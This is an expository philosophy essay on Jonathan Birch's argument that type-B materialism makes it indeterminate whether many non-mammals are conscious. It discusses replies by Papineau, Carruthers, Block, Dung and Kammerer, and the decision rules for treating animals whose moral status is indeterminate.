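# Jonathan Birch on materialism and the moral status of animals

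## What consciousness is supposed to do in ethics

Jonathan Birch is a philosopher at the London School of Economics who works on the minds of animals. In "Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals", Birch (2022) argues that type-B materialism, a popular theory of how mind relates to brain, has an awkward consequence for ethics. The theory holds that consciousness is something physical, although nobody could work out which physical thing it is just by reflecting on the concept. Birch argues that if this is true, it is indeterminate whether many non-mammals, such as birds, fish, octopuses and insects, are conscious. It is then also indeterminate whether their interests deserve the priority that we owe to a conscious being. Birch does not assert that type-B materialism is true. His conclusion is that, on this theory, there may be no answer to whether a crab feels pain, rather than an answer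 we don't know.

Birch's draft *Ethics and the Mind-Body Problem*, dated 31 March 2021, contains an earlier version of the argument. The *Philosophical Quarterly* accepted the revised paper on 3 December 2021 and published it as *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* in its 2022 volume, pages 795 to 815.

### Consciousness and the mind-body problem

Being conscious can simply mean being awake. Birch points out that wakefulness cannot be what matters morally, because patients in a vegetative state go through cycles of sleep and waking, as do fish, crabs, insects and octopuses. Nobody disputes that they do, but this does not tell us how to treat them. Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, comes closer. A being has it when information is available to it for reasoning and for the rational control of action, including speech. But we could establish that a crab uses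 information in this way and still wonder whether it feels anything. That question is about phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with toothache.

Many experiences also have valence, meaning that they feel good or bad. Pain, hunger and boredom have negative valence, and warmth and joy have positive valence. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Sentience and Moral Status* that some writers use "sentience" for consciousness in general and others only for experience that has valence. Birch told Marchegiani in *Interview with Jonathan Birch* that he uses the word in the narrower sense.

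Philosophers often approach the question of how a physical brain can have experiences through zombies, imaginary beings identical to us in behaviour and molecule for molecule, but with no experience. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, but the argument Chalmers (2002) sets out in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* requires only that they could have existed. The argument is that we can conceive of zombies without contradiction, that what we can conceive in this way is possible, and that if a world could match ours in every physical respect and still lack consciousness, then consciousness must be something over and above the physical. This moves from an epistemic gap (we can't deduce the facts about experience from any amount of physical information) to an ontological gap (the facts about experience are not physical facts).

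Dualists accept that conclusion. Materialists reject it but disagree about where the argument fails. Type-A materialists deny that there is any lasting epistemic gap. Analytic functionalists, for instance, hold that our concept of consciousness is the concept of a state with a certain functional role, so the idea of a being with all our functions but no consciousness makes no sense on reflection. Strong illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. Chalmers counts this as another form of type-A materialism and thinks the dispute between illusionists and functionalists is largely verbal. The dispute is harder to treat as verbal in ethics, because a moral theory that relies on consciousness may need serious revision if there is no such thing. Birch grants this but thinks ethicists need not worry too much, since they can simply deny strong illusionism.

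Type-B materialists concede that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. In the version that concerns Birch, they explain the epistemic gap by the peculiar nature of phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think about our own experiences. I can think of a pain by attending to how it feels, and a neuroscientist can think of the same pain as a pattern of firing cells. Reflecting on either concept will not lead us to the other, but both may refer to the same physical event. Yetter-Chappell reports in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism* that most physicalists hold this position, although she thinks it is mistaken. Because it treats consciousness as real, it looks much safer for ethics than illusionism.

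### The higher priority principle

A being has moral status if at least some of its interests matter morally in their own right, not merely because they matter to someone else. The simplest way to connect consciousness to ethics would be to say that only conscious beings have moral status. Hedonic utilitarians accept this, and so did Tom Regan in his theory of animal rights. Birch does not assume it, because he wants a premise that could also be accepted by people who believe that plants, foetuses too young to have experiences, or patients who will never wake have moral status.

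Birch asks us to suppose that doctors discover that a patient they had thought permanently unconscious sometimes has experiences. Her interest in food and water now has a stronger claim on them than it seemed to have before. Birch thinks the same holds when we find that an animal we had thought wholly unconscious has experiences. And if we had to choose between the interests of a conscious animal and a non-conscious one, we should favour the conscious animal.

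Chalmers's own judgements about zombies suggest that the comparison is easier to defend. In his version of the trolley problem, we must choose whether a runaway trolley kills a conscious human or some zombies. With one zombie on the other track, he judges firmly that we should save the human. With five, he still thinks so, but less firmly. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of humanoid zombies, he has no clear view, and says that in practice he would kill the chicken. Birch needs only the judgement that we should save one human over one zombie, whereas a defender of the doctrine that only conscious beings have moral status must save the chicken and let the whole planet of zombies die.

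Birch leaves open how much priority consciousness brings. The priority might be lexical, so that no quantity of non-conscious interests could outweigh a conscious one, or it might be a finite "consciousness multiplier" that gives conscious interests extra weight. If the multiplier were ten, for example, the interests of eleven non-conscious beings would together outweigh an otherwise equal interest of one conscious being. The phrase "higher priority" covers both readings, as well as the view that non-conscious beings have no morally significant interests.

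Several philosophers, including Peter Singer, hold that valenced experience justifies this priority. Birch considers valence and experience separately to see whether either would be enough on its own.

Valence can probably occur without experience. On Peter Carruthers's account, valence represents value without concepts, and nothing in that requires awareness. Birch cites as suggestive, but not conclusive, an experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones even when pictures of the money appeared too briefly for them to notice. A reinforcement learning algorithm, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn more numerical reward, also represents value. Most people suppose that it feels nothing, and intuitively any interests it has carry no moral weight. Brian Tomasik has argued that such algorithms do matter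 morally, but Birch observes that Tomasik's reason is that they might be conscious, and that he does not claim unfelt value would be enough.

Experience without valence is harder to judge. Chalmers imagines a "philosophical Vulcan", more extreme than those in *Star Trek*, that sees, thinks and remembers consciously but never feels anything as good or bad. It may still want to advance science or help its family because it judges these things important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that Vulcan lives matter about as much as ours. He supports this intuition by considering people whose feelings are very faint. If we say they matter less than others, we must say the same of actual people with a narrow emotional range. But if they matter as much as anyone, it is hard to see how the last small step down to no feeling could make an enormous moral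 difference.

A contrasting case, from the philosopher Andrew Lee, is an animal whose whole conscious life is an experience of slight brightness, which it neither likes nor dislikes. Birch finds it plausible that consciousness adds nothing to this animal's moral claims. He similarly told Marchegiani that a being that experiences only light and dark, and is indifferent to both, has no interests. Chalmers is less sure and leans towards granting even such a simple creature partial moral status, though he says the intuition is weak.

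On Birch's account, the Vulcan differs from the brightness animal because events that help or harm the Vulcan's interests register in its experience. The Vulcan has projects that it has reflected on and endorsed, and it is consciously aware of their success or failure. The brightness animal's experience does not reflect how its life is going. Most animals cannot reflect on and endorse projects, but their interests register through valence, as when an injury hurts. Birch compares valence to money. For an animal, it is a currency in which its interests show up. People, who can reflect, may also come to value pleasure for its own sake, as some people come to value money.

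This leads him to the higher priority principle. If a being has interests that register in its conscious experience, for example through feelings of pleasure or pain, those interests deserve higher moral priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. Requiring similar behaviour stops us from attributing to consciousness a difference that really comes from greater intelligence or a richer social life.

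The Vulcan case is the most disputable step in this derivation. According to Chalmers, Declan Smithies argues that a being without feelings would have no good reasons for action and no moral status. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and hold that each can occur without the other. Even if Smithies is right, Birch could keep his principle. Valence would then be the only way for interests to register, but the later argument would not change, because Birch relies on valence for fish and octopuses.

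Birch himself points out a larger gap. He does not explain why it should matter so much that an interest registers consciously and not in some other way. He says there may be a deeper explanation, or this may simply be ethical bedrock. That is a fair place to stop with readers who share the intuition, but it gives no argument to someone like Kammerer, who thinks that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance (*Sentientism still under threat*, 2024).

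Birch's draft of March 2021 tied consciousness to moral status more directly than the published paper does. In the draft, he argued that a capacity for phenomenal consciousness is necessary for a "step change" in moral status, whether from none to some or from a basic kind to a higher one. He called the result "phenomenality-linked moral status", a term he admitted was awkward. The question about an octopus was therefore whether it belonged to a special moral category, whereas in the published paper it is how the octopus's interests rank against those of an unfeeling counterpart. Birch also changed the role of valence. In the draft, valence gives interests to beings without rational agency, while in the published version it lets such beings register their interests in experience. The later wording leaves room for an animal to have interests, say in being fed, whether or not it feels anything.

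### Crook's octopuses

Given the principle, much depends on which animals are conscious, because evidence of valence is already good in many species. Birch's example is a 2021 study of Bock's pygmy octopus by Robyn Crook of San Francisco State University. Crook used a conditioned place preference test, a common way to find out whether mice and rats are in pain (*Octopus 'Teachers' Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, Scientific American).

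She first let each octopus roam between two chambers, one with striped walls and one with spotted walls, and noted which it preferred. The next day she injected some of the animals in one arm with dilute acetic acid and confined them in the chamber they had preferred. Others received harmless saline. In another part of the experiment, she followed the acid or saline with an injection of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and kept the octopuses for twenty minutes in the chamber they had liked less. When the animals could choose freely again, those given acid avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while those given only saline had not changed their preference. Octopuses given lidocaine after acid moved to the chamber where they had experienced its effects, but those given lidocaine after saline did not. The animals injected with acid also groomed the injection site, and lidocaine stopped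 the grooming.

The avoidance is strong evidence of valence. A reflex that pulls an arm back does not explain why an animal later avoids a place, so the octopus must in some way store the injury as bad and use that in choosing where to go. The evidence that octopuses value relief is weaker than Birch's 2022 summary suggests. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, a review Birch co-authored, Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out that Crook had no group that received acid first and then saline instead of lidocaine. Without that group, one cannot tell how far the animals were drawn to the lidocaine chamber and how far they were merely avoiding the chamber where the acid had hurt them. Schnell and colleagues therefore have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief. In the published version, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), however, they have high or very high confidence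 that octopuses meet six of their eight criteria for sentience.

Even if the experiment had included the missing control group, it would not have settled whether the octopus felt anything. If people can respond to the value of money they never consciously saw, an octopus might respond to the badness of an injury without experiencing it. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, similarly conclude that Crook's findings fit with pain that is felt as bad but do not directly establish subjective feeling. Birch told Marchegiani that such behaviour clearly raises the probability of sentience. In *Animal sentience*, Browning and Birch call for better methods of telling conscious from unconscious affect in animals. Such methods could eventually settle whether the octopus felt anything, but only if there is a fact about this to discover.

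## Why there may be no fact about which animals are conscious

A question can lack an answer because a word is vague. A man losing his hair may reach a stage at which he is neither bald nor not bald, and counting his hairs will not settle the question. Birch thinks that any materialist should expect a few such borderline cases of consciousness, and that they do little harm. He thinks type-B materialism also leads to indeterminacy that has a different source and affects far more animals.

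### Borderline cases

Birch illustrates the mild form with a hypothesis from Aru and colleagues. On this view, conscious states are patterns of activity linking the thalamus and the cortex, supported by pyramidal neurons in the fifth layer of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The neocortex evolved gradually, so some ancestors of the mammals would have had a cortex that was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. On the hypothesis, it would be indeterminate whether they were conscious. Birch expects later theories to be vague in the same way, because new brain structures evolve through tiny changes to old ones.

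This conflicts with the common intuition that consciousness is either present, however dimly, or absent. Birch thinks materialists should give up that intuition and accept having to do so as a drawback of their view. He does not expect borderline cases to cause much trouble in ethics. There may be no living animals with a half-layered cortex, and every living mammal clearly has a neocortex. Scientists also look for natural kinds, categories that match real divisions in nature, and most things fall clearly on one side or the other. If a proposed basis for consciousness left most animals on the borderline, that would be a reason to look for a better one.

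### One concept and two properties

Radical indeterminacy arises when nothing settles which of two quite different properties a concept refers to. The philosopher David Papineau illustrates this with an old Arctic word for whale oil (Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*). A petroleum product later arrived that looked and worked just like whale oil. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain chemistry and origin. Nobody had needed to draw this distinction before, so past usage doesn't settle which of the two the word meant.

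Birch argues that our concept of consciousness is in the same position if type-B materialism is true. His argument starts from the idea that what a concept refers to normally depends partly on what we believe about the thing. For example, I believe that platypuses are mammals that lay eggs. This is true of platypuses and hardly any other animal, which helps explain why my concept of a platypus refers to them.

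Our beliefs about consciousness give the type-B materialist much less help in identifying what the concept refers to. We tend to think that consciousness is irreducible, that no physical account could explain it, and that introspection reveals its whole nature. Type-B materialists hold that many of these beliefs are false, so the concept must refer to a physical property despite them. They can keep some other beliefs, such as that consciousness has physical effects, and that we often remember our experiences and can imagine new ones. But Birch thinks these beliefs are not enough to single out one property.

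People can refer to things they badly misunderstand if they defer to experts. A patient with confused ideas about arthritis still refers to arthritis, because she means whatever doctors mean by the word. Deference does not work for consciousness, because we are supposed to grasp the concept by reflecting on our own experiences, and textbooks explain it by referring to those same experiences.

The remaining option is that my concept of consciousness refers to a physical property by tracking it. I judge that I am conscious of a blue sky and not of digesting my breakfast. If all the states that I would judge to be conscious share a physical property, and no others have it, my concept tracks that property, and the type-B materialist can say that this is enough for reference. But in *Prospects for the Scientific Study of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Birch follows Papineau (2002) in thinking that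 we track more than one such property.

One of these is a high-level functional property, which Birch calls F. According to the global workspace theory, F is entry to a system that broadcasts information for use in memory, speech and planning. Other theories place F slightly earlier, in a fragile short-term memory, or slightly later, when we have a thought about our own mental state. The other property, N, is the neuronal mechanism that realises F in humans, perhaps a sudden "ignition" of many cortical regions involving pyramidal neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Birch assumes, optimistically, that science will eventually agree on what F and N are. Even then the problem would remain, because F and N occur together in humans, and all our judgements about our own consciousness fit both.

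Other beings can have one property without the other. Suppose a crow has a global workspace. The neocortex evolved after the ancestors of mammals and birds separated, so the crow's workspace must run on different neural machinery. The crow would then have F but not N, as would a robot with a silicon workspace. If our concept of consciousness refers to F, both are conscious, and if it refers to N, neither is. If nothing settles which property it refers to, there is no fact about whether the crow is conscious, however much we learn about its brain. This problem could affect many species, since Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the workspace theory, expects to find a global workspace in all mammals and probably in many birds and fish.

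Birch allows that all mammals may share N, in which case mice and dogs are conscious on either reading. But this depends on how finely we describe N. If we mention only networks of neurons firing together, N might include the crow, and if we add details of the human prefrontal cortex, it might exclude the mouse. Papineau notes that we can describe people physically, physiologically, neuronally and computationally, and that each level is likely to supply further candidates. Nothing in our use of the concept decides between these either, so they add to the indeterminacy. They also make the line around the mammals look less secure than it does with only F and N.

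### No fact, or a fact that we cannot find

We could not settle the matter by finding a being with F but not N and asking it. Papineau imagines such a being, a silicon doppelganger organised exactly as we are but made of different material. If we prick it with a pin, it will say that it is in pain, because its organisation guarantees that it will say what we say. It is truly reporting pain if pain is that organisation, but its words mean something else if pain is the physical state found in humans. We would have to know what pain is before we could interpret the answer.

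The same difficulty could arise between people. Papineau imagines that men's and women's pain mechanisms turn out to carry out the same computations with different arrangements of neurons. Women could then take other women's reports of pain at face value, but not men's, because they could not rule out that pain depends on how the neurons are arranged.

This shows only that we could not find out, and Papineau accepts that this alone does not show there is nothing to find. His further reason is that phenomenal concepts refer by tracking human experiences, and tracking cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together in humans. He therefore says that not even God could tell whether the doppelganger is in pain.

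Papineau holds that the doppelganger's own state is definite, but that it is indefinite whether this state is similar enough to ours to fall under our concept. Some may object that there must either be something it is like to be the doppelganger or not. He thinks this objection seems compelling because we unreflectively picture experience as something extra, beyond the physical and functional properties. Carruthers takes the same view in *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020). He writes that if we knew everything about the functional, representational and neural workings of a salmon or a honey bee, we would know all there is to know about its mind.

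Ned Block disagrees. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), he discusses Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and supposes that Data matches us in every respect covered by our common-sense understanding of the mind but differs from us physically. Block thinks it is an open question whether Data is conscious. Birch presents him as holding that there must be a fact here that we cannot know, but Block's position is weaker on both points. He allows that Data might be a borderline case, and he says that we currently have no conception of what evidence could justify a belief either way, though we may acquire one.

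Block replies to Papineau's objection by arguing that there may be a fact about whether Data is conscious even if materialism is true. Consciousness might be the organisation that Data shares with us, or it might be the property of having either our physical make-up or his. We have no idea how to establish either identity, but that does not make either one false. Block also argues that we cannot settle the question by deciding how to use a word. Once we decide whether "water" covers heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, there is nothing left to ask. But if we decide to apply "conscious" only to beings built like us, we can still wonder whether Data's states feel the same as ours.

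Papineau's account predicts that we will go on wondering whether Data is conscious, so the fact that we do gives Block little support. Anyone who pictures experience as an extra ingredient will feel that a decision about how to use the word "conscious" has left it out. Saying that consciousness might be the organisation that Data shares with us is not enough either, because that identity is definitely true or false only if our concept of consciousness already refers to one property. Block says that whatever feels like consciousness is consciousness. But for a materialist, two beings feel the same only if they share the relevant physical property, and we still have to say which property that is. If tracking alone fixes what the concept refers to, Papineau has the stronger argument.

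### "That sort of neighbourhood"

Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion with an analogy that he also uses in *The Positive Semantic Argument*. In Birch's version, someone sometimes remarks that a place is "that sort of neighbourhood". She may be unable to say exactly what she means, and she is not deferring to anyone else's usage. Her remarks track both low deprivation and low gun ownership, which always go together where she lives but not in another country. We could find out which neighbourhoods in the other country are of "that sort" by showing them to her. Even if we never show her any, there may be a fact about what she would say, and that may be enough for her phrase to refer to one property.

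Carruthers thinks our concept of consciousness works in much the same way. We attend to our own experiences and think of them as "that sort of thing". To test whether a monkey's mental state is of that sort, I would have to encounter it as I encounter my own states and then see what I judged. Carruthers holds that there is no fact about what I would judge. Even the test is hard to describe, because a monkey's state surrounded by my memories and concepts might no longer be the same state. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, slides for a talk, Carruthers (2018) concludes that we stipulate which animals are conscious rather than discover it. He thinks we should ask instead how different minds work, and how much minds organised in those ways matter.

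Carruthers focuses mainly on functional properties that we can describe in more or less detail. A monkey might have a global workspace of some kind but not one with the specific architecture of ours, so on his version of the argument there may be no fact about whether some mammals are conscious either. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, expects such partial matches in every species, because no other creature will exactly replicate whatever constitutes consciousness in us. If he is right, Birch is too relaxed about borderline cases. Most living animals probably either have a neocortex or lack one, but it is much less clear that they divide so neatly into those whose workspaces are enough like ours and those whose workspaces are not. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, notes that Carruthers's argument extends easily to other cognitive theories of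 consciousness, but objects that it proves too much.

### Could successful predictions fix the reference?

Nicholas Shea suggests another way to select one property. In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (2012), he proposes that our concept refers to whatever property explains the success of the inductions we make with it. Suppose the person in the analogy predicts that someone will soon pick up the litter, because this is "that sort of neighbourhood". If low deprivation explains why she is usually right, and low gun ownership does not, her phrase refers to low deprivation. Bayne and Shea (2021) defend a strategy for finding measures of consciousness by treating it as a natural kind. If Shea's proposal worked, such a strategy would have a definite property to measure.

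We do make successful inductions about consciousness. I am likely to remember what I see consciously and unlikely to remember what I see unconsciously. People can usually imagine colours if they have consciously experienced them, and struggle to if they haven't. Birch accepts this but denies that it favours F over N. We can explain the link with memory at the cognitive level, by how F connects with the memory system, or at the neural level, by how N connects with the cells that implement memory. Both explanations work, and they complement each other. The case of deprivation and gun ownership is different because neither of those realises the other.

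To separate F from N, we would need inductions about beings that have only F. We might find that insects remember information better after it enters their workspace. Birch objects that counting this as a successful induction about consciousness begs the question, because it assumes that the insects were conscious when the information entered the workspace, and so that the concept of consciousness refers to F. He compares this with a problem that Matthias Michel raises about pain in fish. To find out whether very different brains can produce pain, we need to know whether fish feel it, but to know that, we first need to know whether such brains can produce it.

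The charge of circularity is fair, but Birch's claim that F and N explain our successes equally well is easier to dispute. He allows in a footnote that Shea's proposal may help with Carruthers's problem. When we choose between finer and coarser descriptions of the workspace, the best one may contain just enough detail to explain the links with memory and imagination. N seems to contain more than that, since a different mechanism that broadcast the same information to the same kind of memory system would produce the same link. This argument concerns only broadcasting and memory, so it does not assume that beings without N are conscious. Birch can reply that a neural explanation needs neural detail and that neither level has priority. His answer to Shea therefore depends on not ranking the two levels, and anyone who thinks more general explanations are better has some reason to favour F.

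### Other theories of consciousness

Dualists do not face this problem in the same form, because they accept the beliefs that type-B materialists reject. If the special, non-functional property we seem to find in ourselves exists, our concept of consciousness can refer to it. Russellian monists can say something similar. They hold that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that its inner nature either is conscious or provides the ingredients of consciousness.

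These views face other problems. Birch says their defenders must explain why we should believe in such properties, how we could learn which animals have them, and how they fit with a scientific picture of the world. Papineau presses the last point against dualism, arguing that if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical pain would have no effect on what we do. Russellian monists must also explain how the inner natures of many particles combine into the experience of a whole animal. If they say this combined consciousness is whatever property our first-person judgements track, they too will have to choose between F and N.

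Analytic functionalists define consciousness by its functional role. Birch suggests that, on their view, the word "consciousness" might be ambiguous between the property of having a state that plays this role and the neural state that plays it in humans. Each meaning would be definite, and ethicists would have to decide which one matters. Analytic functionalists would also have to explain why zombies seem conceivable.

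### Dung's reply and Kammerer's answer

In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), Leonard Dung argues that this kind of type-A materialism can avoid this indeterminacy. He was answering Kammerer, who had used the indeterminacy argument against the moral importance of consciousness without restricting it to type-B materialism. Dung points out that Birch needs type-B materialism to set aside most of our beliefs about consciousness. If consciousness is an ordinary high-level property, these beliefs can help determine what the concept refers to. Dung's examples are that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it, that a system that merely looks up its responses in a table is not conscious, and that a brain as complex and interconnected as ours is normally enough for consciousness.

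Such beliefs need not be true by definition. We pick out water as a clear, odourless liquid, but the word refers to H2O, including H2O that does not fit the description. Similarly, our beliefs about consciousness might pick out a natural kind even if some of its members do not fit them. Dung also says that ordinary people and philosophers seem to think of consciousness as usually either present or absent. He therefore expects an analysis of the concept to identify a property with few borderline cases, leaving only mild indeterminacy.

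Kammerer answers this last point with a story about identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves as Bob and are never seen together. Someone who has met both thinks Bob is one man, and at any moment each twin is definitely either in the room or not. Neither fact makes that person's concept of Bob refer to one twin rather than the other. Similarly, even if we believe that consciousness is a single, definite property, our concept may refer to more than one such property.

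Kammerer then asks whether our other beliefs would favour a functional property or a neural one. The beliefs about look-up tables and human brains fit both. More specific intuitions conflict. Many people think that the population of China would not form a conscious mind if its members jointly carried out the functions of a brain, which suggests that neurons matter. But many also think that a person would remain conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with silicon parts that did the same work, which suggests that function matters. Philosophers disagree about how strongly to weigh each intuition, so no particular weighting is plausibly part of the concept we share.

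Kammerer does not test Dung's example about reports in this way. The example does not clearly favour function, even though a robot could report objects too. The reports that give us reason to believe the generalisation come from humans, who have both properties, and the word "usually" allows for a robot that reports objects without being conscious of them.

Dung is right that materialism alone does not entail radical indeterminacy, but this does not count against Birch, whose conclusion assumes type-B materialism. Dung also does not show that our shared beliefs would pick out a single property, and Kammerer gives good reason to doubt that the proposed examples can do so. Kammerer adds that if our shared conception were rich enough to settle the matter, philosophers would disagree much less about consciousness. That is weaker evidence, because people can share a concept and still disagree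 about how to analyse it. A strict functionalist could also say that the concept is defined by its role and that the intuition about China is a mistake. But a type-A materialist who relies on our intuitions to fix the reference still faces the indeterminacy that Birch attributes to type-B materialism.

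## How to act when an animal's moral status is indeterminate

Birch's main argument assumes type-B materialism and has three premises:

1. The higher priority principle is true.
2. For many non-mammals, whether their interests register in conscious experience depends on whether their valenced states are conscious.
3. It is indeterminate whether the concept of consciousness refers to N, which non-mammals lack, or to F, which many of them have.

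He concludes that for many non-mammals it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) doubts that ethics can settle what the concept of consciousness leaves open. If we could show that a property the crow has is what matters morally, its interests would deserve priority whether or not the word "conscious" applied to it. Birch divides materialists into those who think consciousness is a single natural kind and those who think the word refers indeterminately to several kinds. Two candidates, distinguished by Dehaene, Kouider and Lau, are the global broadcasting of information and the brain's monitoring of its own computations. On the "many kinds" view, Birch sees no acceptable way to decide whether only one of these matters morally, either is enough, or both are needed. We can't settle it by choosing whichever kind involves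 feeling, because the word "feeling" is just as indeterminate on this view, and adding a further fact about where the feeling is would turn the view into dualism.

In the book, Birch also presents the "single kind" view as a serious alternative, and says that most current scientific theories of consciousness are versions of it. He therefore treats indeterminacy as a problem for some materialists, whereas in the paper he argues that any type-B materialist will find it hard to avoid.

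### Deciding without a fact to go on

Suppose one mouse and three birds each face 10 units of suffering, and we can spare either the mouse or the birds but not both. Assume for simplicity that the interests of non-conscious beings count for nothing. If our concept of consciousness refers to F, all four animals are conscious, and we ought to spare the birds because 30 units outweigh 10. If it refers to N, only the mouse is conscious, and we ought to spare the mouse. Nothing settles which property the concept refers to, so nothing settles whether we ought to spare the mouse or the birds.

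We still have to decide how to treat an animal when its moral status is indeterminate. Birch therefore takes a distinction from the philosopher Robert Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) between objective obligations, which depend on how things really are, and decision oughts, which concern what an agent ought to do in practical deliberation. A decision ought may be definite even when the objective obligation is not. If decision oughts were indeterminate too, our deliberation about animals would break down. Birch calls a rule a "blocking principle" if it prevents this by giving a definite decision, and he tests four of them.

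### Choosing freely and sticking to it

Williams proposes that a choice is permissible in deliberation unless it is determinately wrong. Neither choice in the example is determinately wrong, so we may treat the birds as conscious or as non-conscious. An observer who takes no side on indeterminate matters could not condemn us for either choice, but could condemn us for inconsistency. The rule therefore requires us to stick to our first choice unless our views on other relevant matters change.

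Someone who spares the mouse must then also spare one mouse over a thousand birds, and must disregard fish and octopuses whenever their interests conflict with a mammal's. Williams admits that such a rule can make us queasy, because one arbitrary choice may commit us to a long series of decisions that we would have thought wrong had we first chosen differently. Birch thinks "queasiness" is too weak a word. The first choice would rarely matter again if only a few animals were borderline, but under radical indeterminacy it affects every conflict between a mammal and any other animal that might be conscious.

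Birch also imagines a species of bird that evolves a human capacity for introspection and ethics. One of these birds forms a concept of consciousness by attending to its own experiences, as we do. It is indeterminate whether this concept refers to F, which the bird shares with us, or to N*, the neuronal mechanism that realises F in birds. Following the first rule, the bird decides to treat all beings without N* as non-conscious. It then gives humans no more priority than it would give to unfeeling beings that behave like them.

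The bird has made no mistake about our brains or its own concept. It could equally well have chosen F and treated us as conscious. But because the rule permits both choices, we could not use it to object to the bird's choice.

### Treating all of the animals as conscious

The other three rules require us to treat an indeterminate animal as conscious wherever it might suffer. They differ on what to do when its interests conflict with those of a determinately conscious animal.

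The second rule draws no distinction between the two. We count the birds' suffering in full and spare them, because 30 units outweigh 10. Birch objects that determinate obligations should take priority over indeterminate ones. If we can save only one of two animals from torture, and only one is determinately conscious, it seems wrong to ignore that difference.

His objection is clearer if the example has one mouse and one bird. Sparing the mouse is then permissible whether our concept refers to F or N, because the two animals count equally if it refers to F and only the mouse counts if it refers to N. Sparing the bird is permissible only if the concept refers to F. Yet under the second rule, neither choice is better than the other. The objection is weaker with three birds, because sparing the mouse is then wrong if the concept refers to F.

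The third rule gives absolute precedence to the interests of determinately conscious animals. We would spare the mouse even if there were three million birds. Taken literally, this rule would also allow a person's slight interest in cheaper eggs to outweigh any amount of suffering by hens.

The fourth rule gives determinately conscious animals extra weight but not absolute precedence. We multiply their interests by a number that Birch calls a "determinacy multiplier". If the multiplier is 2, the mouse's 10 units count as 20, and we spare the birds. We spare the mouse only if the multiplier exceeds 3.

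Birch thinks the third and fourth rules might work if few animals were borderline cases. But if indeterminacy is radical, the rules favour mammals simply because mammals share our neuronal mechanism, and the reflective bird could use the same rules to discount us. The fourth rule also requires a multiplier, and it is hard to see how we could choose one that isn't arbitrary. Birch describes us as caught between denying that determinacy matters at all and chauvinism about our own branch of the animal kingdom.

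Dung says the difficulty is that every option wrongly erases either the difference between determinate and indeterminate moral status or the difference between indeterminate moral status and none. That fits the first two rules, but the third and fourth preserve both differences. Birch objects instead that those two are chauvinistic.

The reflective bird also weakens Birch's objection to the second rule. The mouse is determinately conscious according to our concept, but its status is indeterminate according to the bird's, even though nothing about the mouse itself differs. It is determinately conscious according to our concept because that concept got its reference from brains like the mouse's, and it is hard to see why this should strengthen the mouse's claim to our help. The second rule therefore looks less objectionable than the others. We could also amend it so that determinacy only breaks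 ties, in which case we would spare the mouse over one bird but not over three. The reflective bird would still break ties against us, which is a kind of chauvinism, though much milder than ignoring our interests whenever they conflict with a bird's.

### Why precaution does not simply carry over

Birch adapted the last three rules from a precautionary principle he defended in 2017 for cases in which an animal is either conscious or not, but we do not know which. Under this principle, if a widespread practice causes extreme negative valence in such an animal, we should err on the side of treating it as conscious.

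Birch begins *The Edge of Sentience* with a case that shows why caution makes sense under uncertainty. At 26, Kate Bainbridge developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. But there was a fact about what she felt, and they were wrong about it. When she could communicate again, she described how painful and frightening it had been to have fluid suctioned through her mouth.

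The book develops this caution into a framework for policy. A being is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility that it is sentient, in Birch's narrower sense, and it would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility. The evidence must also be rich enough for us to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. Birch proposes that all adult vertebrates meet this standard, along with adult octopuses, crabs and insects. Making decisions that risk causing them to suffer is then reckless or negligent if we don't consider which precautions would be proportionate.

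Birch recommends that democratic bodies such as citizens' panels, rather than experts alone, decide how to act. These bodies would ask whether a proposed response is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. His own proposals include bans on octopus farming and on boiling animals alive without stunning them first.

We can also handle uncertainty with probabilities. If we thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the three birds in the example were conscious, their expected suffering would be 12 units, against 10 for the mouse, and we would spare the birds. At 30 per cent it would be 9 units, and we would spare the mouse. Research could change our estimate. Dung argues against the strongly pessimistic view that sentience is unknowable, but points out that if it were, moral status would be unknowable too. Even then, our estimate would concern a real fact.

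If it is indeterminate whether the birds are conscious, there is no fact about whether they are. Treating them as unfeeling may still be wrong, but it would not be a mistake about such a fact, as it was for Bainbridge's carers. We could pretend that our concept refers to either F or N, with a 50 per cent chance of each. Each bird's suffering would then count for half, which amounts to a determinacy multiplier of 2. But no evidence could show that 50 per cent was a better figure than 20, and the figures would change again if we added the properties Papineau finds at other levels of description.

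The framework remains useful to anyone unsure whether type-B materialism is true. If another theory is true, a crab might be determinately sentient, so ignoring the crab risks a real mistake. Only someone convinced that there is no fact about whether the crab is sentient loses this reason for caution, and would need to rely on something like the second rule instead.

### Denying that consciousness has this role

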